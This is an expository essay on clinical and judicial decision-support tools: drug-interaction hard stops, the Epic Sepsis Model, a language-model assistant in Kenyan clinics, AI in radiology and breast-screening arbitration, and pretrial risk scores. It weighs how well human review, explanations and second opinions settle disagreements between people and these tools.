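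Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs produced 342 alerts. The researchers counted a "desired response" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. But after six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none of them came to harm.

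The hard-stop group had 194 alerts and 111 desired responses, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's rate. The stop therefore prevented roughly 85 orders, but it also caused four known delays. That might be worthwhile if several of the patients whose orders it prevented would otherwise have bled, but these figures don't show how many would have. The researchers also counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug.

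The trial is strong evidence against flags that people cannot easily override. The researchers had picked a single, well-known danger, yet the combination was sometimes the right treatment. More such exceptions will come up with a tool that flags many kinds of decision. A hospital that uses a near-mandatory stop therefore needs a quick way to grant exceptions at any hour.

### Counting the cases that clinicians missed

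Override rates describe how people respond to a tool, but a better measure of its value is the number of cases it catches that people missed. These can be a small fraction of all the cases it detects, as a study of the Epic Sepsis Model showed. The model regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and was developed by Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records that many American hospitals use.

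*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model reached the alert threshold in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 843 of these, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

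Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model therefore raised alerts on about 38 patients for each one whose treatment was late. Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, reports that 60% of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway, so about 680 had neither an alert nor timely treatment. In all, clinicians were late in treating about 865 patients, and the model identified roughly a fifth of them.

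Total accuracy would again be misleading, since a program that never raised an alert would have scored 93%, compared with 80% for the model.

Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company replied that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians would otherwise have missed, and that hospitals set their own thresholds. The researchers had given the same number as evidence of low sensitivity. Whether finding them justifies alerts on almost 7,000 patients depends on how much harm the delays in treatment caused and how much attention the alerts took from other patients. Late antibiotics are also only a rough sign that clinicians missed the sepsis, since they may have suspected it and waited for test results.

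A tool can also seem to predict what clinicians already suspect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same model on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 using only those that also came before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or treatment.

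The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score that was supposed to alert the doctor. Kamran and colleagues counted any order for intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as suspicion. This broad definition may have excluded some alerts that would still have been useful. But a failsafe has to work on cases where clinicians have not yet acted, and the model did badly on those.

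In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognizing sepsis. It outperformed the first version at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

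False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. For each score that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours can reduce the number of alerts, but it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The new study is also limited as a test of a failsafe, because its definition of sepsis required blood or other fluid cultures and antibiotics. That definition left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, for whom an alert could matter most.

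Even an imperfect alert can help if staff act on it. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomized study of Epic's alerts for 598 patients in one emergency department, conducted before the second version existed. The 285 patients whose alerts reached staff received antibiotics sooner than the 313 whose alerts the software silenced.

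### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Language models can check a much wider range of decisions than a sepsis score or a list of drug pairs can. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool based on a language model at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who treat everything from coughs to chronic disease after three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

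The first version of the AI Consult tool gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background. Each time a clinician moves on from a section of the notes, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which returns a grade, a reason and a suggested action.

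| Grade | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The red alerts work as a failsafe, and clinicians can acknowledge one without changing anything. The checkmark goes beyond a strict failsafe because it also signals agreement. Penda added it after finding that when nothing appeared, clinicians would wait in case an alert was still coming.

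Penda had to adjust the timing of the check as much as the threshold. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. When the check ran earlier, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next, unfinished section, which could set off another red alert.

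Penda set the threshold by giving the model examples of each grade. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, always called for a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history at first produced too many red alerts, so Penda made that rule more lenient. The gaps were real, but filling all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too much.

A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect. She heard an abnormal heart sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the defect. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. Her account is only one case, but it shows how a flag can lead to new evidence.

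### What changed when clinicians had the alerts

Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult from late January to mid-April 2025. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how much lower the rate of clinically important errors was in the AI group.

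| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, this meant one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The first month's differences in diagnosis and treatment could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians' responses help explain the change. Korom and colleagues tracked visits that were "left in red," meaning at least one section still had a red grade at its last check. The tool also ran invisibly for the control group, so they could compare the two groups. At the start, both left about 35% to 40% of visits in red, which suggests the alerts were having little effect. Penda made the software faster, appointed colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their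 peers'. The AI group's rate fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%.

The share of visits that received a red grade on a first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to include in their notes to avoid a red grade, and the notes grew longer.

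These figures are evidence against a fixed limit on how often a failsafe can interrupt before people ignore it. Red alerts appeared in more than a third of visits, far more often than flags in breast screening, yet clinicians acted on more of them over time. But these clinicians had coaching and knew that Penda was tracking their responses. Some still complained of alert fatigue, and among the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates, those rates rose again toward the end. The extra work also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the control group.

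The physicians' ratings partly support the grades. The physicians found important treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red grade for treatment, 54% with yellow and 34% with green, so a green grade was weak reassurance. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about the same whatever the grade.

Physicians rated only the written record, so a clinician who documented the same care more fully could score better. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair.

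Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Follow-up calls reached only about 38% of patients. Penda's safety reports included no case where the tool's advice caused harm, but they included two deaths that correct use of the tool might have prevented. One was in the control group, where the clinician could not see the red alerts. The other was an infant in the AI group, early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always display, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

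OpenAI funded the study, helped analyze and report the results, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several of its employees were co-authors, alongside Penda staff. The raters did not know which group a visit came from, which limits bias in their ratings, but an independent test was still needed.

### A randomized trial of patients' outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results of that test in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

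The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer to one more failure per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

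The notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Better-documented decisions may lead to better health, but an effect on treatment failure is hard to detect because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does.

Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, a check that override rates alone don't provide. They judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. Unlike the prescribing figures, these results suggest that clinicians often had no good reason for setting advice aside. They don't show that every alert was worth an interruption, because advice can be safe and appropriate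 without making much difference to the patient.

During the main period of the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians and compared their response rates. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, so their trial tested the alerts under ordinary conditions. The effect on patients could be larger where clinicians act on more alerts.

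## Ways to settle a disagreement

The red alerts in Kenya came with an explanation and a suggested action, yet clinicians often set sound advice aside without good reason. An explanation alone may therefore not settle a disagreement. The doctor can also look for new evidence about the patient, or another person can judge the case.

### What one radiology department did differently

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for ten months. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool, and followed a two-step workflow. In most of the observed cases, the tool's output differed from the radiologist's judgment, and the output never came with an explanation.

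| Department | Task | Tool's output | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Find lung nodules on CT scans and judge whether they may be cancer | Circles on the scan | Investigated the marks and often changed the diagnosis |
| Breast | Find signs of cancer on mammograms | Shapes on the image | Dismissed the marks after a brief look |
| Pediatric | Estimate the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand | An age in years and months | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed the estimate |

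The chest radiologists investigated each area the tool had circled. They zoomed in and scrolled through neighboring slices of the scan, because a white spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. They also changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. For one radiologist, Dr. T, the tool had marked three spots he had not reported. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He could check whether the spots looked like nodules even though he never learned why the tool had marked them.

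The breast radiologists also knew where the tool's marks were, but location alone was not enough to settle a disagreement. They saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Many marks fell on scars or harmless calcium deposits that they had already noticed. One radiologist said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

The pediatric radiologists had only a single X-ray and a textbook with one standard image for each year of age to work from. They could not tell how the tool had arrived at a figure such as 11 years and 8 months. The tool's algorithm could have shown which parts of the X-ray mattered most to the result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

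Part of this pattern may arise because some disagreements come from oversights and others from differences of judgment. Chest radiologists worried about missing a nodule among hundreds of similar white spots, and a circle could show them one they had missed. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality they had already seen was malignant, and a mark on it added no information about malignancy.

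Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure whether the chest radiologists' changes made their diagnoses more accurate. The breast radiologists may also have been right to dismiss most of the marks. But the comparison suggests that a flag is more useful if doctors have time to investigate it and something more to examine.

### Whether explanations separate right advice from wrong

Some philosophers and designers want the tool to give reasons. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical practitioners should be able to understand how a model reached its recommendation, so that they can decide whether to change their own judgment and can improve their practice. *Unlocking the black box*, based on 28 interviews with clinicians from Norway and Egypt, reports that explanations led clinicians to question AI output more. More questioning would improve decisions only if it helped clinicians accept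 right advice more often than wrong advice.

Berger and colleagues examined earlier experiments in which 1,423 people made more than 50,000 decisions under 16 forms of AI support, most of which included explanations. They found no clear overall pattern in how well people separated right advice from wrong. In one experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation that highlighted parts of the image and named the features the AI had detected. They were no more accurate with the explanation than with the AI's diagnosis alone. In experiments on judging the tone of beer and book reviews, explanations raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

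Accuracy rose much more in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, but apparently for a different reason. People could hardly do the task unaided and were right 51% of the time, while the tool was right 87% of the time. Adding a heatmap of the words that had influenced the tool's answer made people about 11 points more accurate than showing them the answer alone. But adding a heatmap that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by about 7 points, and adding a statement of the tool's accuracy raised it by about 13.

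Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. They probably worked by making people follow the tool more, which helps when the tool is far more accurate than the person. Stating the tool's accuracy also encouraged people to follow it, but gave them a good reason to. This supports telling doctors how often earlier flags were right, though judging hotel reviews is very different from practicing medicine.

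Kempt and Nagel doubt that current explanation methods can give the kind of reasons a colleague would. These methods show which features of the data were associated with a result, but the doctor has to work out what the association means, relying partly on assumptions they already hold. Kempt and Nagel would therefore treat an explanation as additional evidence, but not as an independent check on the doctor's diagnosis.

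### New evidence about the patient

A doctor who can order another test may not need to know why the tool disagreed. In the invented screening program, the tool flagged 101 people whom the reader had passed, and 5 of them were ill. Suppose all 101 have another test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are unrelated to the tool's. On average, 4.5 of the ill people and 9.6 of the healthy ones would test positive. A positive result raises a flagged person's chance of being ill from 5% to 32%, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.6%.

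A further test can settle a disagreement only if it draws on different information, as an ultrasound scan does when it shows something that a mammogram hides. Further tests also cost money and can do harm, so someone still has to decide which flags justify them. In breast screening, a recall is a way to get new evidence, and arbitration determines who is recalled.

The patient's record sometimes contains evidence that can settle a disagreement. GEMINI's extra reviewers dismissed many flags because earlier mammograms showed the same appearance. However, people may use such evidence less when they can see a tool's output. *Does AI Crowd Out Context* reports that radiologists who saw an AI prediction together with a patient's clinical history relied less on the history. The history should count for somewhat less, because the AI makes the information from the image more precise. But the reduction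 was about 2.6 times as large as was justified under the researchers' statistical model, and it occurred in all but the most skilled groups.

A failsafe avoids this problem during the first reading, but the problem could return when the doctor reopens the case with the tool's mark on the screen, which is when the history may be most useful.

### A compulsory second opinion

When the evidence doesn't settle a disagreement between a doctor and the system, the doctor can ask a colleague. Kempt and Nagel would require this whenever the two disagree, and they call the requirement the "rule of disagreement."

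Kempt and Nagel's argument is about responsibility. A physician who adopts the system's diagnosis cannot check the reasoning behind it, and one who rejects it cannot say what was wrong with it. They compare this to consulting a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees, then dies before the two can discuss the case. They think the physician should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

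A colleague's good record does not replace a discussion, but it still matters. If the colleague had been right in three out of four similar disagreements with the physician, the patient would have good reason to want the physician to take the colleague's opinion seriously. The same is true of a tool, so a second physician's opinion has to be judged partly by whether it leads to more correct decisions than the tool's answer would.

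In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge that physicians might consult the system first and then work backward to a diagnosis that fits. One of their solutions is a "merely reactive" system, which resembles a failsafe.

Jongsma and Sand object that agreement needs justifying too. They point to other remedies, such as more interpretable systems and training physicians to notice when a system's accuracy declines. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule sacrifices some efficiency. They would not apply it where no doctors are available, because a tool's diagnosis may be better than none.

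The rule doesn't specify how much the other physician should know. Kempt and Nagel want the two physicians to exchange reasons, so each must learn what the other thinks. But a physician who hears a colleague's diagnosis before looking at the case may anchor on it.

### A second person who has not seen either answer

Berger and colleagues studied a method they call a "hybrid confirmation tree," which involves no exchange of reasons. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and that judgment settles it.

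The researchers compared this arrangement with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting false headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the human tiebreaker by taking people who had judged the same case without AI and calculating the result for every possible pair.

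The confirmation tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled difference of about 4.5 points. The difference came from how each arrangement settled disagreements. When the advice contradicted their judgment, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. A second person who had not seen the advice sided with the tool in 71% of cases where it was right and against it in 47% of cases where it was wrong.

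The second person was therefore much worse at rejecting wrong advice, but the tool was right in most disagreements. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases. The tool contradicts the first person in about 340 of them, and is right in 210 of those disagreements and wrong in 130.

| How the disagreement is settled | Right decisions when the tool is right | Right decisions when the tool is wrong | Total |
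|---|---|---|---|
| The first person considers the advice | 71 of 210 | 104 of 130 | 175 of 340 |
| A second person judges without it | 149 of 210 | 61 of 130 | 210 of 340 |
| Everyone follows the tool | 210 of 210 | 0 of 130 | 210 of 340 |

On these averages, bringing in a second person is better than giving the first person advice, but no better than following the tool. The second person corrects the tool in 61 cases and wrongly overturns it in another 61. The averages combine very different tasks, and in some datasets the confirmation tree outperformed the tool. A hospital might also prefer it because at least one person supports every final decision.

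Berger and colleagues give a formula for the arrangement's accuracy if all errors are independent and both people are equally accurate. With h for each person's accuracy and t for the tool's, as before:

accuracy = ht + h²(1 − t) + h(1 − h)t

The term ht covers cases where the first person and the tool are both right. The term h²(1 − t) covers cases where the tool is wrong and both people are right. The remaining term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person correctly sides with the tool.

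In the earlier example, the person is 85% accurate and the tool is 95% accurate. They are both right in 80.75% of cases. When they disagree, the second person correctly sides with the first person in 3.61% of all cases and with the tool in 12.11%. The arrangement is therefore right in about 96.5% of cases, compared with 95% for the tool alone, and the second person has to judge only 18.5% of cases. A single person who accepted most of the tool's correct flags and few of its wrong ones was right in about 94.1%.

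The formula also shows when a second person improves on the tool. Two people correct a wrong tool in h²(1 − t) of cases and outvote a right one in (1 − h)²t, so the arrangement beats the tool only if:

h²(1 − t) > (1 − h)²t

For people who are 85% accurate, this holds until the tool's accuracy reaches about 97%. It fails badly for the hotel reviews, because people can barely do that task and a second person would be a poor check on a good tool. The formula gives about 70% accuracy for the arrangement, while the tool alone scored 87%.

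In practice, people and the tool were wrong on the same cases more often than the formula assumes. The averages in the table imply that people working alone were right about 69% of the time, but a second person was right only 47% of the time when the tool was wrong. For a person with 69% accuracy and a tool with 77%, the formula predicts an accuracy of 81%. The averages imply about 77%, the same as the tool's.

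The choice of tiebreaker also matters. Pairing one of the least accurate people with one of the most accurate as tiebreaker beat AI advice by 17 points. Reversing the roles did about 3 points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore reserve its best diagnosticians for disagreements. But disagreements occurred in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so these experts would still have many cases to review.

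### Arbiters who saw the tool's marks

In screening, most people whose cases are disputed turn out to be healthy. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested arbitration under these conditions with mammograms from 45,602 women at two National Health Service screening centers in London. They knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the mammogram.

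The researchers compared two arrangements for the same women. One used the original decisions of two human readers. The other kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with the output of a Google AI tool. Twenty-two qualified readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. One center sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

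The arbiters looked first at the current mammograms and any earlier ones. They then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the tool's marks. They did not see the tool's scores, and their decisions did not affect the women's care.

The table shows how arbitration changed the results. "Before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader or the tool recommended recall. Next-round cancers are those that doctors found at the next screening, about three years later.

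| | Two human readers: before | After | One reader and AI: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity to cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity to interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity to next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

After arbitration, the arrangement with AI was about as accurate as two human readers. It required 53% more arbitrations, but Warren and colleagues estimate that it would still cut total reading time by about 40%.

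With arbitration, the tool did little to help find cancers earlier. The first reader and the tool had together flagged about 124 of the 371 women later found to have interval or next-round cancers. Only about 31 of them were still flagged after arbitration, and most of the tool's apparent advantage over a second human reader had disappeared.

Arbiters overruled the tool's correct recalls of 93 women. Thirteen of the women had cancers that the original screening had found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. The tool can correctly recall a woman but mark the wrong place on her scan, so the researchers checked the marks for the 84 women whose cancer they could locate.

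| What the tool had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only places without cancer | 36 |

The tool had therefore marked a cancer in 48 of the 84 women, or 57%. In the other 36, the arbiters were right that the marked area was not cancer, although the women had cancer elsewhere. Further tests might have found those cancers, but a doctor who examined only the marked area could easily have missed them.

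The arbiters' ability to tell the tool's correct recalls from its wrong ones depended heavily on the kind of cancer. They kept nearly all of its correct recalls for cancers that the original screening had found. For interval and next-round cancers, which an extra check most needs to catch, the tool alone had recalled about 105 women, and the arbiters overruled it for 80 of them. They rejected these correct recalls at about the same rate as its recalls of healthy women (roughly three-quarters, compared with 74%).

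They should not necessarily have accepted every recall, though. Recalling everyone the first reader or the tool flagged would have included about 117 more women with cancer, but also about 3,860 more healthy women. That is 33 needless recalls for each additional woman with cancer, and tests might not have found all of those cancers.

### Why a second opinion worked better in one study

Even among the 8,732 cases that reached arbitration, fewer than 7% involved a woman with cancer. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the tool was right in about 62% of disagreements, and several tasks used equal numbers of each kind of case, such as real and faked videos. An arbiter who knows that most disputed mammograms are normal has good reason to demand strong evidence before recalling a woman. Demanding equally strong evidence before calling a video fake would have lowered accuracy on the faked videos.

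The interval and next-round cancers were also hard to see. Trained readers had already looked at those images and decided against a recall, and some of the cancers may have left hardly any visible sign. Arbitration overturned more than half of the correct recalls for these cancers even when both readers were human, so distrust of software cannot be the whole explanation.

Independence may still have made a difference, because Berger's second person did not know there was a disagreement, while the arbiters in London knew what the first reader had decided and which marks came from software. The arbiters said they were dissatisfied with the tool's assessment in 87% of the correct recalls they overruled, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated. Marks in the wrong place may have contributed, since the overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, more than twice the average for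 all women with cancer.

Earlier mammograms gave the arbiters evidence that the tool did not use. They were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cases, compared with about half of all AI cases in arbitration. Arbiters often said these mammograms had affected their decision. An unchanged appearance is usually a good reason to reject a flag, but in some of these cases it may have been falsely reassuring.

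Also, only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before, and after the study most said they "somewhat trusted" the tool. People may accept more of a tool's output as they gain experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The falling rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they learned when the tool was reliable or became less willing to contradict it.

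It is unclear whether hiding the tool's marks from the London arbiters would have led them to catch more of the cancers. An arbiter who can't see the marks can judge independently but may overlook the same faint spot as the first reader. An arbiter who sees them will look in the right place when the tool is right, but may be quick to dismiss the marks if the tool is often wrong. A program could try to get both benefits by having arbiters record a provisional decision before they see the marks. The experiments on order suggest that people might then stick to that decision, so a trial would need to compare all three arrangements on the same images.

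Sending every disagreement to another person also takes a lot of expert time. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) propose requesting a second opinion only if the disputed finding is urgent and a separate model rates the tool's prediction as trustworthy. The second reader would get a neutral question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without learning the radiologist's or the tool's answer. The reader would get cases both with and without the finding, and so could not guess the answer from the request.

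Sanchez and colleagues simulated second readings using the records of 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital that used an AI tool for chest X-rays. The average disagreement rate was 6.5%. They estimated that radiologists' workload would fall by 4.8% even if 5% of the disagreements on urgent findings went to a second reader, because the software would also handle many findings on which it predicted agreement. The time estimates in the simulation were rough guesses, and one radiologist had written more than 99% of the reports with the tool's output available on the screen. A failsafe would probably produce more disagreements, because the radiologist would decide before seeing the tool's findings.

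## Courts and child protection: scores before a decision and warnings after it

Judges and child-protection workers often decide questions that have no definite answer to check a flag against. This makes it harder than in mammography to know whether a flag was right and to compare a failsafe with decision support. After a mammogram, further tests or a few years of follow-up usually show whether the woman had cancer.

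At a pretrial hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home until the trial. The court will find out if someone it released misses a court date or is arrested again, but nobody learns what the people kept in jail would have done. Researchers call this the **selective labels problem** because the judge's decision selects which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, releases 700 people and detains 300. Police later arrest 140 of the 700 again, a rate of 20%. If the judge had released everyone, the rate could have been anything from 14% to 44%, depending on how many of the 300 would have been arrested again. The court's records therefore can't show whether a tool that would have released 100 of those 300 would have made better or worse decisions than the judge. Researchers can't simply assume that detained people would have behaved like released people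 with the same score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, explains that judges may also act on things the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo.

Decisions in courts and child protection also differ from diagnosis because they depend on forecasts of behavior. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) contrast such forecasts, where some uncertainty always remains, with diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the truth at the time.

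Sentencing decisions are even harder to check against outcomes, because no later event shows that two years in prison was fairer than three. A new arrest after release is evidence about risk, but a sentence also has to reflect the gravity of the crime, and the judge has to justify it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two cases in which the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores at sentencing because judges kept their discretion over how to use them. A judge who changes a sentence after a warning from the tool therefore still needs a reason that comes from the case.

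### How a pretrial score reaches the judge

Almost all the tools that researchers have tested in courts are decision support. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use, is typical. It uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge, but not their race or gender. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights on these factors seem to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no marker for a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to produce a recommendation, such as release or cash bail.

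*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the report that judges received in a large mid-Atlantic city with its own tool. The tool assigned points to each risk factor, such as the number of pending charges. The totals ran from 0 to 73 for missing court and from 0 to 30 for new crime, and the tool grouped them into scores from 1 to 6. The report showed both scores, the recommendation and the risk factors behind them. It also gave details that the tool ignored, including the full charges and where the person lived. A pretrial officer could recommend departing from the algorithm, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

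These tools are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the measure used for the sepsis models, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the validation studies used rearrest or reconviction as the outcome, which misses unreported crimes and depends partly on how heavily the police patrol an area.

Judges may respond to the recommendation as well as to the risk estimate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame for it. A failsafe could make a mistake more damaging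 to a lenient judge, because releasing someone despite a flag leaves a record of an ignored warning, which would look bad if the person then committed a serious crime.

Elections offer some evidence that judges think about blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

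Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. Those reductions aren't trivial, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. They found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In Virginia, which introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, its recommendations lost influence over time.

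### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomized trial of a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in real bail hearings (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A court employee numbered each case as it arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from both lawyers.

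The judge could release the person on a "signature bond," a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail. Some people pay cash bail and go home, so it is not the same as detention.

PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing that shows how the score could matter. The defendant, Armstrong, had missed a court date and had three pending cases, one involving a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defense for a signature bond. The commissioner, the judicial officer running the hearing, called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, ordering a signature bond.

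Such cases were too few, or cancelled out too neatly, to change the overall picture. The table gives results for the 1,891 people whose first hearing fell in the trial's first 12 months. The figures for agreement come from a later analysis of nearly the same data by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
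|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| People who missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
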